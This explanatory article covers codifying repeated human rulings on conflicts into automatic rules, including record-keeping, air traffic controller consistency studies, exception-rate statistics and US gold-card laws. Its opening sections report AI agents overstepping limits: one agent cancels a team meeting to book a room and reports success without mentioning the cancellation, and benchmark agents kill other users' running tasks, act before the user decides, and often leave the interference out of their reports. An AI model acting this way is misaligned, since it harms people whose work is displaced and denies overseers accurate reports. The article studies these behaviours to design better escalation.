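# Turning repeated human rulings on conflicts into automatic rules: when to do it, how, and at what cost

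## How conflicts reach a human arbiter and how rulings become rules

In a 2026 test, researchers asked an AI agent to book an eight-seat meeting room and send invitations to clients. The only suitable room was already booked for a recurring team meeting. The agent cancelled that meeting, booked the room, sent the invitations and reported success without mentioning the cancellation. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents this run as representative of what agents do when a task needs something that someone else is using.

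The agent could have stopped and asked someone in the office to choose between the client meeting and the team meeting. Arbitration here means that a person settles a conflict that has come up inside a working system. It does not refer to commercial or labour arbitration, in which a neutral third party hears a dispute between companies or between an employer and a union. If people keep settling one kind of conflict the same way, the organisation can write their answer into a rule and stop asking them. This saves their time and gives everyone else a faster answer, but the rule then repeats any mistake in the old answers without anyone checking.

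### From conflict to rule

The cycle begins with a conflict, meaning two demands that a system cannot satisfy together. Both may come from AI agents, or a user may ask for something that a written rule forbids. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) lists a few recurring causes: diverging goals, competition for a shared resource, partial information, divided authority and bad timing. In the paper's simulated power grid, two agents conflict even though both are working correctly. One minimises cost and tries to discharge the batteries while electricity is expensive, and the other protects reserves and tries to charge the same batteries in the same hour.

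A conflict type is a class of disagreements that an organisation treats as alike when deciding them, such as "cost against reserves at times of high prices". Somebody has to choose which disagreements belong to each type, and that choice affects how consistent the decisions within the type look.

Software settles many conflicts before they reach a person. In one of the grid procedures, a fixed formula averages the two agents' proposals, giving more weight to the agent that has compromised more. If the agents still disagree after ten rounds, the last average stands. Averaging works for quantities such as megawatts, but not for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to cancel a meeting.

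Escalation means sending a human arbiter a conflict that a system cannot settle or is not allowed to settle. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous agents, sets three triggers: a rule prohibits the action outright, the action cannot be undone, or the agent's reasoning leaves real doubt about whether the action is permissible. The message to the arbiter contains the intended action, the rules that triggered the escalation and the agent's reasoning. An arbiter with a long queue may read nothing else, and all of it comes from the agent that proposed the action. In the meeting-room case, the message could easily have described the client meeting in detail and barely mentioned the team meeting.

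A ruling is the arbiter's decision in one case. The conditions of judgement are what the arbiter knew, was asked, had time for and was accountable for when making that decision. If a log records only "approved" or "denied", anyone who later wants to build on the ruling will have to guess at those conditions.

To codify is to turn a pattern in past rulings into an automatic rule, meaning anything that settles later cases without asking a person: a stored answer, an if-then rule, a standing permission, a trained classifier or an instruction to an AI agent. *Agentic AI in Martech*, a series on marketing technology, gives a hypothetical example in which three agents propose different actions for one loyal customer: an upgrade, a discount and a week without promotions. The series mentions teams that record human decisions in such disputes and use them to train automatic resolution, but it gives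 no results.

*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system that picks out the moments when a person corrects an agent and stores each correction with that person's identity. A language model then compiles the corrections into short imperative rules. Each rule has a trigger, the point in the work where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. A later correction from the same person replaces an earlier one. If two people have given opposite corrections, the system applies the rule of whichever one is asking. For anyone else, it follows the majority of corrections, or applies neither rule if there is no majority.

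On a benchmark of 71 scenarios, agents with these compiled rules scored 95% for compliance with past corrections, compared with 55% for agents given only excerpts from old sessions. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so the score measures how faithfully agents follow corrections, not whether the corrections should be followed. One person's correction is also enough to create a rule. That may be enough for an analyst's formatting preferences, but an organisation needs better grounds for a rule that binds everyone.

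Before switching a rule on, the organisation can do a shadow run, a trial in which the system records the rule's answer but the arbiter still decides. Comparing the rule's answers with the arbiter's rulings gives a first estimate of the exception rate, the share of cases of a conflict type in which a careful arbiter would rule against the usual answer. The definition specifies a careful arbiter because a hurried one may give the usual answer in a case that deserved an exception.

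Once the rule is live, arbiters no longer see the cases, so they stop making new rulings. Audits, in which people review a random sample of the cases the rule has decided, provide a few more. They can also reveal drift, a change over time in the cases or in their right answers that makes the rule less accurate. If an audit finds too many errors, the organisation can send the conflict type back to its arbiters, whose new rulings can then become a new rule.

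### More conflicts than people can settle

Organisations have long turned repeated decisions into rules. They have more reason to do so now that AI agents produce conflicts faster than people can settle them. Some of the best data comes from software development, where a programmer or an agent submits each change as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into a shared project. Two changes conflict when they alter the same lines, or when one edits a file that the other deletes.

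Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, simulated merging 107,026 pull requests written by AI agents and found conflicts in 27.67% of them. They excluded pull requests that had already been merged, so the share among all agent-written changes is probably lower. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4% of agent-written pull requests were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same project. When they tried merging one overlapping pair per project, conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products, although mixed pairs made up only 0.5% of all overlaps. Both studies count only conflicts in the text of the code, so they miss changes that merge cleanly but still break each other, for instance when one adds a required input to a function and the other calls it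 without that input.

The people who would have to resolve these conflicts are already behind on their reviews. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that open pull requests in the open-source project Apache DataFusion rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb tried to give every contributor a proper review but could not keep it up, because creating a pull request now takes far less effort than reviewing one.

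Two surveys support this. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a poll of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the poll. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at one large software company, in which using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty in keeping up.

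Code review involves more than settling conflicts, so these figures measure the load on arbiters only indirectly. But they suggest that overloaded arbiters, who have the most reason to want a rule, make the rulings least suited to becoming one. The same problem arises with the permission prompts that coding agents show their users.

### What agents do when nobody rules

Many conflicts never become cases at all, because the agent settles them alone. Xie and colleagues built ClashBench to measure how often this happens. Each of its 268 test cases has a task already under way (A), a new task for the agent (B) and a resource that cannot serve both. For a resource with a measurable capacity, such as memory or disk space, a conflict exists when

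C_A + C_B > C_R

where C_A is the capacity that the running task occupies, C_B the capacity that the new task needs and C_R the total. Slowing the new task below its required performance also counts. For exclusive things such as a file lock or a room, the two claims simply cannot coexist. Most of the cases concern computing resources, and 20 concern everyday ones such as calendars and reservations.

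The researchers kept a case only if the new task succeeded when the resource was free, had problems while the running task held it, and succeeded again after its release. This rules out failures caused by a badly built test. The agents could technically stop the running task but had no information about whether they were allowed to. The researchers tested 30 combinations of 17 models and three coding tools.

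In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the running task failed its health check. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both working through the coding tool Claude Code. Failure to notice the conflict explains only part of this. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs and deliberately interfered with the other task in 68.5% of those. Without explicit recognition, the figure was 36.1%. A higher rate after recognition makes sense, since an agent generally has to find out what is blocking it before it can remove it.

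The agent often told the user about a conflict without waiting for a decision. Of the runs in which it reported the conflict, it interfered before the user could decide in 65.6%, and it stopped and left the decision to the user in 19.4%.

Asking the agent to avoid affecting existing work helped a little, reducing the share of runs in which the new task displaced the old one to 38.2%. A sentence authorising the agent to stop local processes if necessary raised the share by about six percentage points. That sentence is a standing permission, so even a very loosely worded automatic rule changes what agents do. An organisation that wants conflicts to reach a person will have to block the action by technical means, because asking the agent to hold back does not prevent most of the displacement.

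In 31.9% of the benchmark's successful takeovers that the researchers audited, the agent's final answer mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. Such conflicts produce no ruling and may not appear in any log that a manager reads, so the number of escalated cases can be well below the number of conflicts that occurred.

These percentages don't measure how often agents do damage in ordinary use. Every case contained a conflict by design, agents could act without an approval step, and most combinations of case and setting were run only once. Xie and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test. The results also depend on another AI model's judgment of whether interference was deliberate, although a manual check of 50 cases found that model 98% accurate.

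### Where the person sits in current cloud guidance

Cloud providers advise their customers to decide in advance how conflicts will end. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* warns against running agents in parallel without a clear strategy for contradictory results. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sets out a full arrangement in *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*. Specialised agents do their normal work undisturbed. When two of them collide, one requests a decision from a separate component that AWS calls an arbiter agent. (This is a program, and so not an arbiter in the sense used here.)

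The component applies policies from a configuration store kept outside the program's code, so staff can correct a bad policy without redeploying anything. It then sends its decision back to the agents. AWS suggests a priority order for contested resources, confidence scores for contradictory decisions, and instructions to undo actions that have violated a constraint. If the component cannot resolve the conflict, it notifies a human operator or opens a ticket. AWS also recommends tracking how often conflicts occur, how long they take to settle, how many go to a person, and which agents or resources are involved most often.

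AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration* places these practices on a scale of five levels. At the lowest level, agents coordinate directly and sometimes deadlock. Stored policies with human escalation appear at level three. At level five, the organisation recalibrates its policies continuously from monitoring data instead of in periodic reviews. This last step warrants some caution, because monitoring data show how often and how quickly a policy fired, but a person still has to judge whether the outcome was right.

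AWS's implementation steps end when the conflict reaches an operator. None of them feeds the operator's decision back into the policy store, although that decision is the most direct evidence of what the policy should have been. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* comes closer to doing this. In its example, an agent drafts decisions on claims for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. At first, a caseworker approves each decision while the office measures the error rate. Once the agent has proved accurate on routine cases, written rules let it approve them without a caseworker. The sample policy permits renewals with no change in income and a confidence score of at least 0.92, and it sends any case with a changed income back to a caseworker.

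An organisation can also decide how to resolve conflicts before any rulings exist. Sempf (2026), in *The Arbitration Patterns*, describes several ways to do this when one agent's policy permits an action and another's forbids it. The two sides can agree in advance whose view prevails. For example, the fraud department might take precedence on questions of risk. Another option is to require both sides' consent, so that either can block the action. Such rules are quick and predictable, but they account only for what their designers foresaw.

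### An invented example: the refund desk

Suppose an online shop runs two AI agents. The refund agent reads complaints and proposes payments. The fraud agent looks for abuse and can object to any payment. A customer with an old account writes that a parcel came late and asks for a small refund. The refund agent proposes to pay, and the fraud agent objects because a late delivery is easy to make up. If the shop gave the fraud agent priority, or required both agents to consent, it would refuse every such claim. Instead, it escalates these claims to its customer-service staff, who act as arbiters.

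Each month, the arbiters receive 120 small late-delivery claims from old accounts. They grant the refund in 118 cases and refuse it in two. The manager who reads the log is tempted to make these refunds automatic and assign the staff to other work.

Would the pattern hold with more cases or a different grouping? Is a rule worth the work of writing, checking and maintaining it, given how little time each ruling takes? Were the rulings sound, or did people with a full queue approve all 118 cases without careful review?

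## Recording rulings and deciding which conflicts are alike

The refund desk's log shows 118 approvals and two refusals. These totals suggest a settled question, assuming that all 120 claims were the same kind of conflict and all 118 approvals were the same kind of answer. To check that assumption, the manager needs to know more than the outcome of each case.

### What a usable record holds

For one late-delivery claim, a usable record might look like this:

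| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Facts shown | Order, delivery date, account age and past refunds, as displayed that day | Shows which facts a rule could depend on |
| Options | Full refund, voucher, refusal | Shows what the arbiter chose between |
| Ruling | Full refund of £6 | Gives the answer a rule would copy |
| Reason | "Courier confirmed the delay" | Suggests how the ruling extends to other cases |
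| Arbiter | Staff number | Separates one person's habits from the team's view |
| Time taken | 40 seconds | Helps to find rulings made without reading |
| Later reversal | None so far | Removes rulings the shop no longer stands by |

The system should save the facts as the arbiter saw them, because the customer's refund history will have changed in six months. It should also record where the facts came from. If an agent summarized them, two cases may look alike only because the agent left the same detail out of both.

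The options shown matter because people choose only among those. If the screen offered only "pay" and "refuse", 118 approvals do not show that staff preferred a refund to a voucher. Reversals give one-sided evidence because customers may appeal when they are wrongly refused a refund but will not appeal when they wrongly receive one.

If the log records who made each ruling, the manager can distinguish consistency, where an arbiter rules the same way when the same case comes back, from consensus, where different arbiters rule the same way. If one staff member always pays a refund and another always sends a voucher, each is consistent, but their combined rulings look indecisive. More data won't help, because the shop has to choose a policy. Comparing rulings by name alone can also mislead if one arbiter receives all the difficult claims.

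### The same ruling for different reasons

A log that records only outcomes doesn't show which facts belong in a rule. Two arbiters may both approve a claim, one because the customer has been loyal for years and the other because the courier confirmed the delay. If a new customer then reports a confirmed delay, the first arbiter would refuse the claim and the second would approve it. Before that claim, the log would have shown only that they agreed.

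But different reasons are not in themselves a bad sign. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, had five AI agents decide whether to keep or remove each of 600 social media posts. All five ran on the same model, but their instructions stressed different concerns, such as harm, free expression or the law. They sorted the posts by whether the agents reached the same decision and whether their written reasoning was similar, then looked at how much human annotators had disagreed about the same posts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

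Human disagreement was lowest, at 0.35, where the agents agreed for different reasons. It was 0.64 where they agreed for similar reasons, though only 24 posts fell into that group. Where the agents disagreed, human disagreement was 0.75 if their reasons differed and 0.78 if their reasons were similar. A conclusion may be safer when people reach it for different reasons.

The problem at the refund desk remains. The experiment measured disagreement about the same post, but a rule has to work for the next case, in which one of the reasons may be missing. A cautious rule would therefore pay automatically only when the customer is loyal and the courier has confirmed the delay. Claims with just one of these features would still go to an arbiter until the desk has enough rulings on them.

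Wawer and Chudziak suggest sending a case to a person when the agents reason alike but decide differently, because the agents are probably weighing the same considerations differently. They measure similarity crudely, using a program that turns each explanation into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The designer chooses how close two explanations must be to count as similar, and changing that threshold changes how some cases are classified.

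### Drawing the conflict types

People can define conflict types by hand, listing the facts that ought to affect the ruling and grouping cases that share them. This makes the types easy to explain, but it misses distinctions that nobody thought of. Clustering derives the types from the cases instead. A program represents each case as a list of numbers and groups cases whose numbers are similar.

Clustering can turn up a group that staff had overlooked, such as complaints about one courier. But the program cannot determine which differences should affect the ruling. Two complaints with nearly identical wording may differ only in whether the parcel arrived. Somebody still has to choose the features and the number of groups, read cases from each group and write a definition that staff can apply. The features should not include the ruling, because grouping cases partly by how arbiters decided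 them will make the groups look consistent even if the arbiters were not.

Broad types can hide exceptions. Suppose six of the 120 claims came from customers making their third claim in a year, and both refusals were among those six. Arbiters then departed from the usual answer in 1.7% of all cases but in a third of those from repeat claimants. Automatic refunds would look very accurate overall but would often be wrong for the one group where arbiters were exercising judgement.

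Narrow types can contain too few cases to support a rule. Six cases are too few to show whether repeat claimants need different treatment. Each further distinction leaves fewer cases per type. Five yes-or-no facts produce 32 possible types, with an average of fewer than four of the 120 claims in each. Ten such facts produce 1,024 types, most of them empty. A reasonable compromise is to start with broad types, split one only where the recorded reasons suggest that a fact matters, and leave rare subtypes to the arbiters.

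Rulings need to be grouped by similarity, just as cases do. A £5 refund and a £6 refund may count as the same ruling, but a refund and a voucher perhaps should not. A series of air traffic control experiments shows how much this grouping matters, because the researchers gave controllers the same case repeatedly.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

In air traffic control, a conflict occurs when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The controller resolves it by telling one or both pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Several solutions are usually safe, so controllers can choose different ones without anyone being wrong.

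*Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis (Westin, 2017), describes an experiment from a European project called MUFASA. Sixteen air traffic controllers at Shannon in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in short simulated traffic scenes. In the last week of the four-week study, they met the same scenes with advice from what they took to be an automated assistant. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half repeated a colleague's different solution. The researchers had rotated the scenes and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

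Controllers accepted 56.6% of their colleagues' solutions and 75% of their own, rejecting 64 of the 256 solutions they had chosen themselves. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives the number rejected as 61, or 23.8%.

The 25% may reflect distrust of the machine, or dislike of advice from any source, rather than experts contradicting themselves. The researchers also defined a controller's own solution by only three features: which aircraft received the instruction, whether the instruction changed its heading or speed, and in which direction. A controller who cared mainly about the distance between the aircraft could have thought advice was wrong even when it matched on all three.

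In a 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tried to separate these explanations. They told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a human and some from a machine. The controllers rejected only one of 20 pieces of advice, too few to reveal any bias. Two said they had accepted advice they did not agree with, so "accepted" in a log does not always mean "agreed". The researchers concluded that inconsistent controllers or a wrong definition of consistency in the original experiment could explain the 25%.

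The Shannon data also show why a record should include the conditions under which a person made each ruling. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in heavy traffic and 57% in light traffic. Westin suggests that time pressure in heavy traffic may have cut their evaluation short.

### Four definitions of the same decision

The follow-up also tested consistency directly, without giving participants any advice. In *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) gave nine trainees and five experienced controllers in Sweden the same conflict four times. They disguised the repeats by mirroring the scene and mixing in six runs of other scenes. Two aircraft approached the same point at right angles, at the same speed and from the same distance, so neither was the obvious one to move.

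The researchers found four patterns in the recorded solutions. They called a participant consistent under a pattern if at least three of their four solutions matched it.

| What counts as the same decision | Consistent (of 14) | Same in all four runs | How the consistent participants split |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instruction: same aircraft, same kind of instruction, same direction | 3 | 1 | 2 turned B right, 1 turned A right |
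| Whether the instructed aircraft passes in front of the other or behind it | 11 | 6 | 7 behind, 4 in front |
| Which aircraft ends up behind | 8 | 2 | 7 put B behind A, 1 put A behind B |
| Number of instructions | 8 | 1 | 4 gave one, 4 gave two |

Every participant was consistent under at least one pattern, but the group had no overall consensus. How much they agreed depends on the definition. The participants split evenly on the number of instructions but largely agreed on the result, with seven of the eight who were consistent about the final arrangement putting B behind A.

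The two 2015 papers give different totals for participants who did the same thing in all four runs. The paper on consistency reports seven, a count that ignores the details of the first instruction. The paper on acceptance reports ten. The participant-by-participant results suggest that the extra three are people who always chose the same aircraft or always turned it in the same direction. If always changing the heading and never the speed also counts, the total rises to all fourteen participants.

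The papers also differ on which aircraft usually ended up behind. It is A in the paper on acceptance and B in the other. Westin's thesis, which reanalyses the same runs, also has B, so the labels in the acceptance paper are probably swapped.

The participants' own accounts did not establish which solution they preferred. When asked afterwards how they would solve the conflict, four said they would turn A behind B. Nobody proposed turning B behind A, although 34% of the solutions in the simulation turned B to the right behind A. Westin and colleagues note that controllers often call a solution "obvious" and struggle to explain it. A recorded reason is useful evidence, but it may not describe how the arbiter decides.

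### Why some pattern nearly always turns up

Chance alone produces a good deal of apparent consistency in four runs. Suppose a controller tossed a coin each time to decide whether to turn an aircraft in front or behind. The probability of getting the same answer at least three times out of four is

(1 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 16 = 62.5%

About nine of fourteen coin-tossers would therefore count as consistent under that one definition.

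Using several definitions of consistency makes it even easier to pass by chance. Imagine that the controller also tosses coins to choose which aircraft to instruct first and whether to give one instruction or two. In a simplified version of the task, the choice of aircraft and the choice between front and behind together determine which aircraft ends up behind. That gives four definitions of consistency, and the coin-tosser meets at least one of them 96.5% of the time. In about six out of ten such experiments, all fourteen coin-tossers would pass. We can therefore learn very little about controllers from the finding that every participant was consistent under some pattern.

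The front-or-behind pattern has better support. Six participants made the same choice in all four runs, whereas about two would have done so if each choice were a coin toss. All five experienced controllers met the three-out-of-four standard, and participants who rated themselves as more consistent tended to be more consistent by this definition. But the researchers found the pattern by searching the same solutions that support it, and Westin describes the categories as "exploratory and iteratively derived".

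When Westin applied similar categories to the earlier Shannon solutions, the best definition changed from scene to scene. In one scene, eight of sixteen controllers were consistent about passing in front or behind, and fifteen about which aircraft went first. In another, ten were consistent about passing and seven about order. In a third, all sixteen had the same aircraft go first. The layout of that scene favoured one solution, whereas the 2015 conflict was designed to favour none. Controllers therefore lacked consensus in 2015 on a conflict with no favoured solution, and they may agree far more often in ordinary traffic.

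Consensus can also be limited to one workplace. Westin describes tests of an earlier decision aid, called CORA, in which controllers from Lisbon preferred to turn aircraft, while controllers from Malmö preferred to change the aircraft's altitude. A rule based on one group's rulings would seem well founded to that group but strange to the other.

The remedy is to settle the definitions before looking at the rulings that will test them. The refund desk could use January's cases to define its conflict types and decide which answers count as the same. The manager would write down these definitions, along with the level of agreement that would justify a rule, and apply them unchanged to February's cases. If the pattern fails and the manager revises the definitions, February's cases can no longer test them, so the manager needs March's. How many cases each test needs is a separate statistical question.

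The definition should also depend on what the rule must do. A rule that pays refunds must produce an amount, so agreement that "the customer should get something" is not enough. An automatic system that solves air traffic conflicts must also choose an aircraft, a heading and a moment to act. The 2015 participants varied on all of these. They intervened between 23 and 80 seconds after the start of the scene, and only eight of the fourteen kept all four of their own interventions within a 15-second window. Their solutions might support a rule about which aircraft goes first, but the details would have to come from elsewhere.

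### What happened when researchers modelled individual controllers

A machine-learning program can learn the pattern from each person's decisions, so nobody has to choose it by hand. The follow-up project MAHALO tried this with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, had each controller solve six conflicts six times. They planned to train a personal model on each controller's solutions, a group model on everyone's, and an optimised model that ignored the controllers' preferences.

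The group model had enough data to work, but the personal models did not learn reliably. Each controller had supplied only 36 solutions, which the program had to sort into sixteen narrow bands of heading changes. The researchers instead built the personal models by hand, looking for consistent patterns in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict. A few controllers were highly consistent, but most varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how much distance they left.

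Several weeks later, the controllers received advice from all three models, with mixed results. In one Swedish scene, they agreed more with personal advice than with group advice. In the other, they preferred both personal and group advice to the optimised advice. In one of the Italian scenes, they preferred the optimised advice, and under the simplest display they rated it as closer to their own way of working than the advice modelled on them. The optimised advice differed between the two countries in timing and distance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of personalisation.

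Models trained on one person's decisions can work on a smaller scale. Westin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which van Rooijen and others trained a separate model for each of twelve novices. These models predicted the novices' decisions better than models trained on the whole group did. They were most accurate for the most consistent novices, so this approach still depends on a stable pattern in the person's decisions.

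MAHALO did suggest a better definition of "the same solution", based on the distance between the aircraft, which MUFASA's three features had left out. Controllers tended to respond more favourably to optimised advice when it kept the aircraft about as far apart as they usually did themselves. But the researchers noticed this pattern while examining the data, then divided the controllers into two groups accordingly and compared the groups on many measures. The definition is promising but needs to be tested on new controllers and new conflicts.

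Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) present guidelines drawn from the project in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. They say personal models make sense only where each controller is consistent and controllers differ from one another. They also call for much more data from each person. Even then, they advise checking the models against performance targets, because an accurate copy of one controller's habits can make the whole system less efficient.

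## Testing whether rulings are consistent enough

Suppose the refund desk's manager settled the definitions using January's claims and applied them unchanged to February's. February's totals match January's, with 118 refunds and two refusals among 120 claims, so the observed exception rate is 1.7%. But the rule will decide future claims, and another month might have no refusals or five. The manager needs an upper bound, the highest exception rate still reasonably compatible with February's rulings.

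Such a calculation assumes that the rulings are correct. If the arbiters approved some claims that a careful arbiter would have refused, the true exception rate is higher than the rate calculated from the log, and no formula applied to the log can correct for that.

### How high the exception rate could be

The arithmetic is simplest when there are no exceptions. If the true exception rate is p and the cases are independent of one another, the chance that n cases contain no exception is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to 5%:

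(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The exception rate could still be about 2.5% after 120 unanimous rulings, or 14% after only 20.

When there are some exceptions, the manager looks for the rate at which a sample of this size would contain so few of them only 5% of the time. For two exceptions in 120 cases:

(1 − p)^120 + 120p(1 − p)^119 + 7,140p²(1 − p)^118 = 0.05

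The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two exceptions, and 7,140 is the number of ways to pick two cases out of 120. The solution is about 5%, three times the observed rate of 1.7%. Over a year of 1,440 claims, the observed rate would mean 24 wrong refunds, and the upper bound more than 70.

The manager can also start from the highest exception rate the shop could tolerate and work out how many cases it needs:

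| Exceptions found | Cases needed to show a rate below 5% | Below 2% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |

The refund desk had two exceptions in 120 cases, which narrowly misses the 5% standard. How strict the standard should be depends on what a wrong refund costs.

Splitting the conflict type might help. In the earlier example, both refusals were among the six claims from repeat claimants. The manager could leave those customers to the arbiters and automate the other 114 claims, for which the upper bound on the refusal rate is 2.6%. For repeat claimants, the lower and upper 95% bounds are about 6% and 73%, so the six cases provide almost no evidence about what a rule for them should be. But if the manager noticed this split only after seeing February's refusals, the 2.6% is too optimistic to rely on until March's claims confirm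 it.

### Why waiting for a streak misleads

Twenty identical rulings in a row are weaker evidence of consistency if the manager waited for the streak than if the manager chose the 20 cases in advance. If the true exception rate is 10%, 20 cases chosen in advance would all get the same answer only 12% of the time. But a manager who waits for a streak before writing the rule starts a new count after every exception, and will eventually see 20 identical rulings in a row even at that exception rate.

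The average wait follows from a short argument. Let q be the chance that a case gets the usual answer, and E_r the average number of cases until a run of r usual answers is complete. To complete the run, the desk first needs a run of r − 1 and then one more case. With probability 1 − q that case is an exception, and the count starts again from zero:

E_r = E_(r−1) + 1 + (1 − q)E_r

Solving this step by step from E_0 = 0 gives

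E_r = (1/q^r − 1) / (1 − q)

If one claim in ten deserves an exception (q = 0.9), a desk will produce an unbroken run of 20 (r = 20) after about 72 claims on average, and has an 84% chance of producing one within a month of 120 claims. Even if one claim in five deserves an exception, the average wait is about 429 claims, or less than four months.

The 72 cases would contain about seven exceptions on average. A manager who looks only at the final 20 misses all of them. It is better to choose the number of cases beforehand and count every ruling made since the definitions were settled.

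Checking every month and stopping at the first good result creates a milder version of the same problem. One simple correction is to divide the 5% risk among the planned checks. With five checks, each can use a 99% bound, which is about 4.6/n after n rulings with no exceptions. After 120 unanimous rulings, the manager could then claim an exception rate below 3.8%, instead of 2.5%.

### One arbiter or ten

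These formulas treat 120 rulings as 120 separate pieces of evidence, but if one arbiter made them all, they all reflect that person's habits. If nine arbiters on a team each refuse 1% of claims and the tenth refuses 30%, the team's average refusal rate is 3.9%. If all 120 rulings came from one of the nine, the log would contain about one refusal and no sign that a colleague rules differently.

Survey statisticians adjust for this with a number called the design effect:

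design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of rulings per arbiter, and ρ measures how much rulings by the same arbiter resemble each other. It is 0 if the choice of arbiter makes no difference, and 1 if each arbiter always gives one answer, whatever the claim. Dividing the total number of rulings by the design effect gives the number of independent rulings that would be equally informative.

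Suppose ρ is 0.1. If ten arbiters made 12 rulings each, the design effect is 2.1, and the 120 rulings give about as much information as 57 independent ones. If one arbiter made all 120, the design effect is 12.9, and they give about as much information as nine. With the same observed rate of 1.7%, the upper bound rises from 5% to roughly 8% for the ten arbiters and 30% for the one.

The value 0.1 is an assumption. The office can estimate ρ only if several people have ruled on comparable claims, so it can't tell from a single arbiter's log how heavily to discount that log. The log is still good evidence of what that arbiter will do next, which may be enough for a rule that replaces only that person's decisions.

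The office can test consensus directly by giving several arbiters the same claims and keeping their answers separate. The percentage of claims on which they agree is a poor measure when nearly every claim gets the same answer. Two arbiters who each approved 98.3% of claims at random, without reading any, would still agree on 96.7% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

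kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two arbiters agree on 97% of claims, kappa is below 0.1, barely better than chance, but if they agree on 99%, it is about 0.7. A high kappa means they mostly pick out the same exceptions. Since exceptions are rare, the test set should include extra borderline claims. Agreement on such a set doesn't measure how common exceptions are in an ordinary month, so the office needs a random sample for that.

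### Earlier and later rulings

A rule applies to future cases, so the office should check whether its arbiters' answers have been changing. The simplest check is to divide the rulings at a date chosen in advance and compare the two periods. If both of February's refusals came in the second half of the month, that would be weak evidence of a change, because both would fall there by chance about one time in four.

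Suppose instead that there had been eight refusals, one among the first 60 claims and seven among the last 60. If refusals fell at random across the month, seven or more of the eight would land in the second half about 3% of the time. Before combining the two periods, the manager should check whether something changed between them, such as a new arbiter joining, a change in shop policy, or customers sending a different sort of claim.

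This kind of comparison misses small changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the exception rate from 2% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, the desk would need more than 1,100 claims in each period, which is over nine months' worth. If the two periods look alike, the manager can rule out a large change but not a doubling of the exception rate. Because exceptions are rare, drift is also hard to detect once a rule is live.

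### What a shadow run adds

Even if the log shows that arbiters nearly always pay a certain kind of claim, a program may not be able to recognise that kind of claim. It might classify "late and damaged" as a simple late delivery, or treat a missing delivery date as a delay. A shadow run tests the written rule on new cases exactly as they arrive, including badly described ones.

The arbiter should rule before seeing the rule's answer. Otherwise the arbiter may accept an answer that seems wrong, as two of the Swedish air traffic controllers did. In AWS's food-assistance example, caseworkers approve a draft the agent has already written, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a separate ruling.

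When the rule and the arbiter disagree, either may be wrong. A second person should read those cases and some of the cases where they agreed, since both may be wrong for the same reason. The bounds for past rulings also apply here, so 59 shadow cases without an error are enough to show an error rate below 5%. If staff rewrite the rule halfway through, the count starts again, because the earlier cases tested a different rule.

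A shadow run with no errors can still miss rare exceptions. If one claim in a hundred should be refused, there is a 30% chance that a month of 120 claims will include none of them. Staff can write test cases for rare but serious exceptions and check how the rule handles them.

### Gold cards: a threshold written into law

Several US states have put a test of this kind into law. American health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. The insurer may doubt that a treatment is necessary, so a reviewer rules on each request. A "gold card" exempts doctors from this requirement once the insurer has approved enough of their past requests.

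Under the gold card law Texas passed in 2021, a doctor needed a 90% approval rate over six months to earn an exemption for a particular service, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The state's insurance regulator added a minimum of five requests. It had first proposed 20, while the doctors' association lobbied for no minimum, according to the Texas Medical Association's *"Gold Card" Final Rules Heed Some, But Not All, TMA Recommendations*.

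The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reported in 2025, citing testimony from the regulator, that only 3% of providers in Texas had met the standard. Some doctors may have fallen short because they made too few eligible requests, rather than because their requests were poor. Each gold card applies to one service and one insurer, and the law covers only state-regulated insurers, which have about a fifth of the market. A doctor with an excellent overall record could still make only three eligible requests in six months.

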